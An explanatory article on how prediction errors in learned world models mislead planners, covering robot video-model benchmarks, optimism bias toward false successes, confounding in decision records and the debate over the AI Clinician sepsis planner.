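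More seriously, δ is the largest error over all states and actions, including any that the training data never covered. The ramp alone sets δ to 0.28, which cuts the safe horizon to 2.9 steps when ε = 1, even if the model is perfect everywhere else. Nobody can measure that largest error for a learned video model, and the theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions. Engineers therefore can't use the formula to set a real planner's horizon, although it explains why accuracy limits the horizon.

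In 2015, Nan Jiang and colleagues found that a planner with little data should use a shorter horizon. But the planner then ignores whatever lies beyond that horizon. A robot that looks three steps ahead may start up a ramp whose slippery part is ten steps away.

### Two minutes of robot video

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast errors grow in current video models by comparing their predictions with real recordings. Each of its 335 test episodes shows a robot or a human hand making several attempts at a task, such as picking fruit or pulling a drawer. A model receives the first image and the complete record of actions, and must generate the rest of the video without seeing another real frame. The human-operated episodes last about two minutes, and roughly 40% of the attempts in them fail.

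The benchmark uses scores from 0 to 100. For physical correctness, a model that reads images and text checks the predicted frame at the end of each attempt against statements that are true of the real one, for example that the gripper is holding the green cup. Spatial alignment measures whether the arm and the objects stay where they were in the real video, and a third score compares how those regions look. The overall score is the average of the three. These are the results for human-operated episodes on a robot called AgiBot G2:

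| Model | Overall, first 30 s | Overall, full episode | Physical correctness, first 30 s | Physical correctness, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 54.0 | 26.6 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 |

Cosmos 3 Nano ranked second and IRASim last in the first 30 seconds, but they swapped places in longer predictions. Anyone who chose between them on a 30-second test would have picked the worse one for long predictions. GE-Sim 2.0 declined least, but its developers had pretrained it on the G2's predecessor. Its lead over the next model in the first 30 seconds was 19.9 points on the G2 and 6.8 on a different robot.

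The full-episode scores include the first 30 seconds, so predictions near the end score worse than these averages. Compounding may not explain the whole decline, because the G2 training episodes last only about a minute, and the second half of a test takes the models past that length.

All the models tracked the arm much better than the objects it handled. In the first 30 seconds on the G2, Cosmos 3 Nano scored 89.4 for arm alignment and 45.4 for object alignment, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. In one episode, a model scored 80.8 for arm alignment but left a drawer open that the real robot had closed. The arm is easier to predict because the model receives its commands as input. A planner also has those commands, so it needs the model to predict their effect on the drawer.

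Duan and colleagues checked their scores against the judgements of 119 people, who agreed with the scores in 88% to 93% of comparisons. But the benchmark doesn't include a planner, so its scores don't show how many of these errors would change a decision. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) measured prediction error and the loss from planning in simulated networks of agents and tools, and found that the two rose together as the horizon grew.

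### Which errors matter

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested whether total prediction error indicates how well a planner will do. In their small grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six describe distractions, such as a coloured light and objects that move at random.

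The researchers built 48 models by taking the true rules of the world and adding random noise to the relevant numbers, the irrelevant ones, or both. They also trained seven neural networks. In most comparisons with the noisy models, the planner tried all 256 sequences of four moves and replanned after every move.

Two of the noisy models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the planner reached the goal in 97% of episodes with one and 37% with the other. The more successful model had noise only on numbers that were irrelevant to the decision, while the other's noise fell mainly on relevant ones. Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with total error, but −0.84 with what the paper calls decision-relevant prediction error, which is the average squared error over a ten-step rollout, counting only the numbers that affect the decision.

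Noise on the relevant numbers did more damage when the planner looked four steps ahead than when it looked one step ahead. Noise on the irrelevant numbers did no damage at any search depth. Very small errors in position were also harmless, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square.

Which errors matter depends on the task. In a second version of the world, the coloured light showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise on the light succeeded 82% of the time, down from 97% when the light meant nothing. Another model with a slightly larger total error, all of it from noise on a different light, stayed at 97%.

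The contrast between 97% and 37% shows what can happen, but not how often it does. The planner scored positions with a table of exact values that used only the six relevant numbers, so noise on the others could not have affected it. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven trained networks. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error was trained without the irrelevant numbers, and it led to success in only 4% of episodes because its rollouts drifted away from the training data. Another network was trained on random moves, which rarely included the agent picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it didn't predict that the agent would be holding the key after picking it up, so the planner never reached the goal.

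The measure also requires knowing in advance which numbers matter. The researchers knew because they had designed this world, and their attempt to estimate relevance from data failed.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) found a similar mismatch in LeWorldModel, a model that works from images. The study compared three trained versions on a task in which a point has to move between two rooms through a door. Their one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions reached the goal more often when it was 25 frames away, but at 100 frames the least accurate version reached it in 80% of trials and the other two in 14% and 26%. These results come from one task, with a single training run for each version.

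The fault may also lie in how the planner scores its plans. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that optimise a plan of H steps but carry out only the first K before planning again. A planner that scores such a plan by its final state is judging it at a step the robot never reaches under that plan. Scoring the plan at step K instead restored performance on the two-room task and an object-pushing task. Failure on distant goals therefore doesn't prove that the model's errors have compounded.

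### Errors that leave the value unchanged

Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a condition under which a model's errors don't affect planning. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if

R^π + γP^π v = R̂^π + γP̂^π v

for every policy π and every function v in those sets. Each side applies the Bellman equation once, with the policy fixed. The model may predict the wrong next states as long as they are worth the same on average.

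Suppose the robot always falls on its left side when it slips, while the model predicts that it falls on its right, and either fall delays it by 50 minutes. With a slip rate of 30%, the total variation distance is 0.3, but the model's estimate of the ramp's value is exactly right. The simulation lemma still counts this error in full because it uses only the size of δ, regardless of how the error affects the estimated value.

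*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such models can leave out parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. Grimm and colleagues argue that the same principle helps explain MuZero's success, since MuZero learns to predict rewards and values without having to reproduce its input images.

The equivalence holds only for the chosen policies and value functions. If they include every policy and every function, only the true transition probabilities satisfy the equation. A planner searching for better behaviour can therefore reach policies for which the model is not equivalent. In a 2024 analysis cited by Wang, Fan and Huang, Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was accurate on the kind of play it had trained on but generalised poorly to unfamiliar policies.

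### What replanning corrects

*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) notes that replanning after every action keeps a prediction error from carrying over into the next plan. The models in WorldOracle ran without such replanning. But even a system that replans compares its options using rollouts, and *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026) points out that errors still compound within each rollout.

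Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, bounded how much performance a robot loses by continuing to follow an old plan. If the robot replans only every m steps, the bound contains a factor that can be as large as m × L^(2m), where L is again the most by which one step can multiply a difference. At L = 1.1, this factor can reach 1.2 when the robot replans at every step and 67 when it replans every ten steps.

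L can also change during a single task. When a robot opens a door, the same small hand movement turns the door much further near the hinge than far from it. AdaReP therefore replans only when the robot has drifted from the prediction by more than a certain tolerance, which it tightens where small movements have large effects. In tests with a real robot arm, it succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 for replanning at every step, and used the model over 80% less. Frequent replanning is thus unnecessary while the predictions remain accurate.

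Replanning corrects a robot's estimate of its position, but the robot still has to get back on course. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduced small errors into simulated robot tasks and tracked whether the errors grew. Errors that grew when the robot followed a fixed block of actions rarely shrank when it could replan. The study measured only how the errors spread, not how often the robots would have failed.

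Replanning also does not help with an error that the model repeats every time. The simulation lemma assumes that the policy observes the true state at each step, yet the error at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 can still be half the total reward. In the breakdown example, the robot can confirm after every step that it has not broken down. But it then replans with a model that leaves out the 1% chance of a breakdown, so it never switches to a slower way of working that would avoid the risk.

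### Why trusting the model is sometimes cheap

In linear-quadratic control, trusting a slightly wrong model does very little harm. The next state, x′ = Ax + Bu + w, is a linear function of the present state x and action u plus random noise w, and the penalty to be minimized is quadratic in x and u. Engineers use this setting for problems such as holding a machine close to a target position. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied a controller that estimates A and B from data and treats the estimates as exact. If the estimation error is small enough, the extra penalty compared with the best controller grows only with the square of that error.

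A one-dimensional example shows why. Let x′ = ax + u + w, where the noise w has variance 1 and the cost is the average of x². The best action is u = −ax. With an estimate â the controller applies −âx, which leaves x′ = (a − â)x + w, and the average of x² settles at

1 / (1 − (a − â)²).

An error of 0.1 in a raises the cost by 1%, and an error of 0.2 raises it by 4%. These increases are small because the cost has a smooth minimum at the best controller, so a small step away raises it roughly in proportion to the square of the step. Larger errors raise the cost steeply, to 33% above the minimum at an error of 0.5 and more than five times the minimum at 0.9. At an error of 1 or more, the system is unstable and the cost grows without bound.

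Mania and colleagues compare trusting the estimates with using a robust controller that Sarah Dean and colleagues designed to allow for errors in them. When the estimates are trusted, the guaranteed limit on performance loss grows with the square of the error. For the robust controller it grows in proportion to the error, but the guarantee holds for larger errors. Trusting the estimates is therefore better when they are accurate, and the robust controller is better when they are only moderately good.

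The delivery robot doesn't benefit from the same smoothness because it must choose either the ramp or the corridor. Near the 20% threshold, misjudging the slip rate by x can waste up to 50x minutes, an amount proportional to the error.

How small an error has to be also depends on the system, and no general minimum exists. When an optimal linear-quadratic controller in continuous time can measure the whole state exactly, it stays stable even if its motors are half or twice as strong as the model assumes. A counterexample from 1978 showed that this guarantee disappears when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. The system in it has only two state variables. Its optimal controller depends on q, the penalty for being off target, and σ, the strength of the disturbances. If m is the motor's real strength divided by its modelled strength, stability requires

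m < 1 + 1/(df), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

When q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10, and the system becomes unstable if the motor is just over 1% stronger than the model assumes. Larger values of q and σ can make this margin arbitrarily small. Mania and colleagues' result also covers controllers with noisy measurements, but only when the model's error is below a limit that depends on the system. For a system this sensitive, that limit would have to be under 1%.

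## Why do robot world models show failed actions succeeding?

Video models of robots often show the robot completing a task when its actions should drop the object or miss it. *MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this optimism bias. Many of the errors described so far can make a plan look either better or worse than it is, but this one mostly makes it look better. If every grasp appears to work, the planner cannot tell which ones would fail.

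### How a model learns to expect success

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and the people who compile them often filter out the failures. Suppose that in every clip the gripper closes on a cup, the arm rises, and the cup rises with it. A model could learn that the cup rises if the gripper is holding it, or that the cup rises whenever the arm does. Both rules fit every clip, so training on them doesn't favor the first. The rules predict different outcomes only when the gripper misses or opens early, which never happens in these clips.

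Yang and colleagues express this idea as a product of two factors:

p(v | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o) × p_residual(v | o, a),

where o is the first image, a is the sequence of actions and v is the predicted video. The first factor is what usually follows such a scene, and the second is how far the actions change that. The formula is a hypothesis about what models learn, since nobody builds them with two separate parts.

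For example, suppose the scene alone makes success 99 times as likely as failure, but the commands include an early release, for which the second factor favours failure by 20 to 1. The combined odds of success are 99 to 20, so the model shows success 83% of the time. If 30% of the recorded attempts had failed, the scene alone might give odds of only 7 to 3, and the same early release would cut predicted success to 10%. Recorded failures would probably strengthen the second factor too, because the model could learn from them what an early release does.

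A model with this bias can still be accurate about the kind of behaviour in its training data. It goes wrong when a planner considers actions that the demonstrators avoided. (Records can also mislead about actions they do contain, if whoever chose those actions knew something that the record omits.)

### How MiraBench measures the bias

Let a⁻ be a sequence of actions that must fail, and let Y = 1 if the predicted video shows success and 0 if it doesn't. Optimism bias is the rate of predicted success under such actions:

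OB = P(Y = 1 | a⁻).

Failure preservation is 1 − OB, which the benchmark reports on a scale from 0 to 100.

Yang and colleagues created failing actions by altering recorded successes in six ways. They halved the commands to the hand, opened the hand while it was carrying the object, shifted its timing so that it let go too early, shook the arms during contact, tilted the wrists by about 46 degrees, or made the arm swing 30% too far. They kept the first image the same. Six of the 12 model configurations took the altered motor commands as input, and the other six took written instructions that described the failure.

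The benchmark also measures how often a model shows a task being completed when the actions are good:

| Model | Input | Task completion | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | commands | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | commands | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | commands | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | commands | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | commands | 68.0 | 17.5 |
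| Cosmos-GR1 14B | commands | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | text | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | text | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | text | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | text | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| WanX | text | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | text | 100.0 | 35.9 |

"GR1" marks models trained further on data from a humanoid robot called GR-1. This fine-tuning raised task completion for the smaller DreamDojo from 14 to 92 but cut its failure preservation from 48.7 to 23.1. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model trained mostly on successes learns to depict normal task execution but not to represent failure.

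### Does fine-tuning make the bias worse?

A model that can hardly depict success will rarely depict false success. Suppose a model ignores the actions completely and shows success equally often whether they are good or bad. Its failure preservation would be 86 with a task completion rate of 14%, but only 8 with a rate of 92%, even though it ignored the actions in both cases. Yang and colleagues recognise this problem and give an example in which Wan 2.1 showed the task failing even with the original instruction, so a low bias there reflects an inability to depict success.

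But this can't fully explain the DreamDojo results. By the definition above, the smaller DreamDojo should have scored around 86 before fine-tuning, because it rarely showed success even with good actions. It scored 48.7. The likely reason is how the automated judge detects optimism bias. It compares seven late frames from the rollout with altered actions against the same frames from the rollout with the original actions. If the object is in roughly the same place in most of them, the judge records optimism bias without checking whether the video shows success.

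Two rollouts that fail in the same way therefore count as optimism bias. This may happen often, because two videos of a robot jittering in place look much the same, and human annotators found such jittering in 66% of the failed DreamDojo-14B rollouts they examined.

The score therefore mainly measures whether different actions lead to visibly different outcomes. On that measure, the smaller DreamDojo got worse with fine-tuning. The published percentages are consistent with about 39 test cases per model, which would mean a fall from 19 cases to 9. The larger DreamDojo scored 12.8%, or 5 cases, both before and after fine-tuning. So only one of the two model sizes provides evidence that fine-tuning weakens failure preservation.

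The scores after fine-tuning are stronger evidence of optimism bias. With the fine-tuned DreamDojo-14B, the judge found that altered actions led to the same outcome as good actions in 87% of cases, and the model showed good actions completing 92% of tasks. If both rates apply to the same cases, at least 79% of the altered actions led to a false success. For the fine-tuned DreamDojo-2B, the figure is at least 69%. The judge makes mistakes, but it agreed with human annotators on 87% of clear cases for DreamDojo-14B and 82% for DreamDojo-2B.

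The scores of the text-driven models are harder to interpret. For Happy Horse, the judge used a more lenient question and missed two thirds of the bias people saw. Some instructions don't clearly describe a failure. In one, the robot grasps an apple with its wrist bent at an unnatural angle and then moves the apple to place it in the crate, so a video of success could be a correct response. Other instructions are clearer. One said that the robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails, but Wan 2.2 showed the robot lifting it.

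### Small changes that make a policy fail

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran robot policies inside seven world models and compared the results with those of the same policies in a conventional simulator.

In one test, they looked for small changes to a scene that made a policy fail. They moved, turned or resized an object in steps, ran the policy ten times at each setting, and kept pairs of neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They collected 60 of these pairs in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. Across the seven models, 400 of the 420 predictions (95.2%) understated the change in success rate.

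In one pair, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Only two of the models predicted a decrease, each of 20 percentage points. Four predicted an increase and one predicted no change.

The researchers chose pairs with large changes, so even random guesses would usually understate the changes. The changes were real, since repeat runs in the simulator reproduced them to within 2 points on average. But understating a change doesn't show that a model is optimistic, because a model that shows the policy failing at both settings understates the drop just as much as one that shows it succeeding at both.

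The pairs are therefore better evidence that the models respond too little to the scene. The models also often failed to predict which setting was worse. The best scores were 68.5% for changes in position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size, with ties counted as wrong. A planner that used these models to choose an approach angle could easily pick one that fails.

Even when a model correctly shows that a policy fails, it may show the wrong kind of failure. In a task of ordering blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of its simulator runs and while placing it in 16%. Inside DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would try to improve the policy's placing, when its main problem is grasping.

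### False successes and false failures

To find out which way a model errs, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, used a signed measure of bias:

Bias = (1/K) Σ (ŝ_k − s_k),

where ŝ_k is the success rate that the world model shows and s_k is the rate in the simulator. They averaged over K = 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, with ten runs of each. A positive result means that the model is too optimistic. They compared their own world model, DreamTrue, with an earlier one called Ctrl-World:

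| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (out of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (out of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Signed bias, percentage points | +5.42 | +0.42 |
| Average absolute error in success rates, percentage points | 12.92 | 7.08 |

DreamTrue's bias is close to zero partly because its 12 false successes almost balance its 11 false failures. For a planner, the share of failures shown as successes matters more, and that is 18% for Ctrl-World and 8% for DreamTrue. This share also matches MiraBench's definition of optimism bias.

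False successes do more harm when more of the candidate plans are bad. In this test, 40% of the runs really succeeded, and 76% of the successes that Ctrl-World showed were genuine. If only 5% of a planner's candidates would work and the error rates stayed the same, only 20% of the successes shown by Ctrl-World would be genuine, and 36% of those shown by DreamTrue. With either model, a planner that kept only the plans shown succeeding would be left mostly with false successes.

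### Training a policy inside an optimistic model

A policy that trains inside an optimistic model can learn to prefer actions whose failures the model shows as successes. Suppose a robot can grasp an object in two ways. In reality, grasp A works 60% of the time and grasp B works 30% of the time. The model shows 10% of A's failures as successes, but 80% of B's, so inside the model A succeeds 64% of the time and B succeeds 86% of the time. As training shifts the policy from A to B, its imagined success rate rises from 64% to 86%, while its real success rate falls from 60% to 30%.

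Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported a milder version of this in *WoVR*. They trained policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The policy attempts a task several times in the world model, and the training algorithm reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If the model shows every attempt succeeding, the policy learns nothing from that group, but if it shows only some of the failed attempts succeeding, the algorithm reinforces the mistakes in those attempts. In tests that used the LIBERO simulator in place of the real world, success in the world model could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind.

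WoVR uses two main remedies. It starts some imagined attempts from recorded images taken shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail, so the model has fewer steps to predict before that point. It also records the improved policy partway through training and uses these recordings to update the model.

Both remedies helped on two groups of LIBERO tasks. With a model trained on 2,500 recordings of the original policy, the final success rate was 77.5%. It rose to 82.5% when recordings of the improved policy replaced 1,000 of these, but fell to 79.7% without the late starting points. The original policy failed in 36% of its test runs on one group and 64% on the other, so its recordings probably included many failures, unlike typical demonstrations. The study did not measure how much these failures contributed.

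Jiang and colleagues also tested their policies on two real robot arms, with 30 trials of each of three tasks per arm. They compared WoVR with WMPO, an earlier method that trains policies in a world model without these remedies:

| Robot arm | Before training | After WMPO | After WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| AgileX Piper | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

WoVR's gain over the original policy on the Franka is much too large to be due to chance. Its 10-point lead over WMPO on the Piper could be due to chance, since each method had only 90 trials. WoVR uses a different and more accurate video model than WMPO, so the two remedies may not account for the whole difference between the methods. A second type of policy improved from 34.4% to 56.7% on the Piper after training with WoVR.

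An imperfect model can still be worth training in, because real trials are expensive. Jiang and colleagues started each method from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, and gave it 2,500 recorded attempts for each of four groups of LIBERO tasks. Reinforcement learning directly on those attempts raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 44.6%. WMPO reached 50.9% and WoVR 69.5%, because both could use the recordings to build a model and then train the policy inside it.

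### Learning from failures that nobody recorded

The obvious remedy for a lack of failures is to record more, like those in WorldOracle's test episodes. But collecting failures on real robots takes time, and Li and colleagues tried to do without them.

Li and colleagues took a recorded movement, shifted the gripper's final position, and calculated the joint movements needed to reach it. DreamTrue generated a video of what would follow. No real video of the altered movement existed, but people could still spot physically impossible events, such as an object rising after the gripper had missed it. Li and colleagues trained a second model to detect such defects, using 31,600 videos that included human-labelled predictions and real recordings. They then used its scores as a reward to train DreamTrue.

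Three people checked the videos for 160 altered movements without knowing which model had made each video. The share of videos with a faulty interaction between robot and object fell from 48.12% to 6.25%. The generated gripper movements followed the commands about as closely as before. Another model, GE-Sim 2.0, had faults in 12 videos (7.50%), compared with DreamTrue's 10, so a low rate is possible without this kind of training.

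The defect detector receives the video but not the commands, so it can recognise a success that is physically impossible but not one that is merely unlikely. If a weak grip would in reality drop a cup nine times out of ten, a video of the robot carrying the cup safely still shows nothing impossible, and the detector has no basis for rejecting it. Li and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained in DreamTrue would do better on a real robot.

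### Mistaking luck for skill

A planner can make a similar mistake even with a perfect model. Some planners take a desired result as input and choose the actions that went with that result in past data. Decision Transformer, a well-known example, takes a target for the total reward. This works when the result depends only on the actions. When chance also plays a part, the planner can't distinguish actions that reliably produce the result from actions that produced it by luck.

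Suppose the delivery robot has made 100 trips. Fifty went through the corridor and took 20 minutes each. The other fifty used the ramp. The robot slipped on 15 of those, which took 60 minutes each, and kept its grip on the other 35, which took 10 minutes each. If someone asks for a 10-minute trip, the planner always chooses the ramp, because all the 10-minute trips in the record used it. But the ramp takes 25 minutes on average, 5 more than the corridor.

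A more modest target doesn't solve the problem. Of the 85 trips that took 20 minutes or less, 35 used the ramp. A planner that copies this proportion takes the ramp 41% of the time and averages about 22 minutes, which is still slower than always using the corridor.

The error comes from treating luck as something the planner can choose. By Bayes' rule, the transition probabilities given success are

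P(s′ | s, a, success) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(success | s′) / P(success | s, a).

The fraction gives more weight to next states that lead to success. For a 10-minute trip over the ramp, it reduces the slip rate from 30% to zero. The planner can choose only the action a, not the next state s′.

Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba analysed this error in 2022 in *You Can't Count on Luck*. To fix it, they group past trajectories by what the agent did, leaving out the effects of chance, and assign each trajectory its group's average result. For the delivery robot, every ramp trip would count as 25 minutes and every corridor trip as 20. A planner told to find the fastest route would then choose the corridor.

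This remedy works only if the record includes the failures. If the staff had deleted every trip longer than 20 minutes, the record would show 35 ramp crossings and no slips. A model trained on it would learn the transition probabilities given success, so even a planner that averaged correctly over all outcomes would send the robot up the ramp.

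## What goes wrong when a model learns from past decisions?

A record that includes every failure can still mislead a planner. People choose actions for reasons, and if the record leaves those reasons out, a model may attribute results to an action when the situation caused them. Statisticians call this confounding. It is common in medical records because doctors give the most treatment to the sickest patients.

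### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients. Half were severe cases and half were mild, but the records don't include severity. A treatment cuts the risk of death from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones, so it helps everyone. The doctors can see who is severely ill, and they treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. On average, the results are:

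| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Mild | 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 16.5 (33%) | 50 | 9 (18%) |

A model that learns from these records predicts that 33% of patients die with treatment and 18% without it. A planner using this model would therefore withhold the treatment from everyone, because the model predicts that doing so would lower the death rate from its current 25.5% to 18%. The rate would actually rise to 30%, whereas treating everyone would lower it to 22.5%.

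The mistake lies in which patients the model averages over. If z stands for severity, the records give

P(death | treated) = Σ P(death | treated, z) P(z | treated),

but a planner that is considering treatment for everyone needs

P(death | do(treated)) = Σ P(death | treated, z) P(z),

where "do" marks an action that someone imposes whatever the patient's condition. Severe cases make up 80% of the treated patients but only 50% of all patients, so the first formula gives them too much weight.

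As long as the doctors keep choosing whom to treat as they did before, the model is perfectly calibrated, because 33% of treated patients do die. Its forecasts fail only when the planner changes who gets the treatment. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, and adding a million more records would give the same two percentages.

If the hospital recorded severity, the model could compare treated and untreated patients of the same severity, but a rough measure may not be enough. Suppose the charts are right about severity for a random 80% of patients, while the doctors still decide by the true severity. Among patients marked as severe, 38% die with treatment and 30% without. Among those marked as mild, 23% die with treatment and 12% without, so the treatment still looks harmful in both groups.

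In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) define a confounder as information that influenced a decision and also affected its outcome. They point out that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset contains every confounder, so researchers have to judge this from what they know about the disease and how doctors make decisions.

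### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to plan treatment from hospital records concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner built to choose the doses.

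Komorowski and colleagues' world model was a table of transition probabilities, which they estimated from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 states. The planner had 25 actions, each combining one of five dose levels for fluids with one of five for vasopressors. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another and left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The reward was 100 points if a patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with a discount factor of 0.99. They then used dynamic programming to find the policy with the highest value in the model.

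The team built 500 versions with different clusterings and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence limit for estimated value on test patients. They then evaluated that policy on a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual decisions. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

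An estimate of 84.5 is suspiciously high. A survivor whose record lasts the full 72 hours, or 18 steps, scores 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3 points. In the second database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. With full-length records and each death scored as −84.3, the average would be (1 − 2 × 0.164) × 84.3 = 56.6, almost exactly the doctors' score. By the same arithmetic, a score of 84.5 means that hardly anyone with a full-length record would die.

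### Which patients the estimate counts

No patient had actually received treatment under the new policy, so the team estimated its value with a method called importance sampling. This gives each patient's record the weight

w = Π π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s),

which multiplies together, over all steps, how much more likely the new policy was than the doctors to choose the action that the patient received. Komorowski and colleagues had their policy take its preferred action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24. Each step at which the doctors chose something else therefore cuts a record's weight by a factor of about 2,400. The estimate depends almost entirely on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have recommended.

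There may be very few such patients. Gottesman and colleagues trained a similar planner on the same Boston database and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had any weight, and those patients' records lasted 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. The planner's model gave an even more optimistic estimate than the records, valuing the policy at about 70. A policy under which nobody died would have scored about 50, and reaching 70 would also have required patients to leave in less than half the usual time.

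The weighting can also favour bad policies. It evaluates a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors using only patients who received neither, and these tend to be the healthiest. Gottesman and colleagues found that never treating anyone appeared to beat every other policy under one version of the method. In the example of the 100 patients, the method would estimate a death rate of 18% for never treating, instead of the true 30%.

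*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) pointed out the same problem in the AI Clinician's published results, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 models. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues acknowledged that the method had kept only the healthiest patients when it scored the no-drug policy. They argued that this could not have raised their own policy's score, because that policy recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave.

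That reply explains the no-drug score, but the AI Clinician's score could still be misleading. A policy can get a higher score whenever doctors' decisions match its recommendations more often for patients who would have survived anyway, even if it recommends plenty of drugs for others.

For a similar reason, the finding that mortality was lowest near the recommended doses is weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three graphs had the same U shape, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. Most recommended doses were small and sicker patients received larger doses, so the patients with large gaps were mainly the sickest.

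Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the AI Clinician and showed a patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model from theirs, built from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and that one patient proves little. The objection is fair, so the example is weak evidence about the original policy. Another of Jeter and colleagues' criticisms doesn't depend on their replication. Vasopressors act within minutes, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one four-hour step. The record may then show a patient with normal blood pressure receiving vasopressors for no apparent reason. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse.

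They also described their work as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready for clinical use. As evidence that the model was sound, they simulated the doctors' policy in it and got a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. But a model can pass this test and still produce bad recommendations. The model of the 100 patients, for example, reproduces the doctors' death rate of 25.5% exactly.

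The two camps in this dispute overlapped. Komorowski, Leo Celi and Aldo Faisal co-wrote both the AI Clinician paper and the 2018 paper with Gottesman, which appeared five months earlier. They and Gottesman also co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), which advises readers to ask whether the system had access to every variable that influenced the doctors. The guidelines conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice, because more patients then count towards the estimate.

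### Six patients who survived

*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) ran the AI Clinician's published code on the Boston data and compared its simulated patients with real medical notes. In one patient state, doctors had most often given very little fluid and no vasopressors, and 148 of the 161 patients treated this way survived. The planner instead recommended large doses of both. Only six patients had received that treatment, but all six survived, so the model rated it higher.

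If the aggressive treatment had the same 92% survival rate as the usual one, six patients in a row would survive 60% of the time. The planner ignored sample size, which exposed it to the optimizer's curse. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in the 100 states where doctors had chosen the recommended action least often. The planner had an average of 6.4 observations of that action per state, compared with 154.5 of the doctors' usual choice. It recommended vasopressors in 87 of these states, although doctors usually gave none in 99 of them. Small samples may therefore explain some of the high vasopressor doses that Komorowski and colleagues had cited in defence of the policy.

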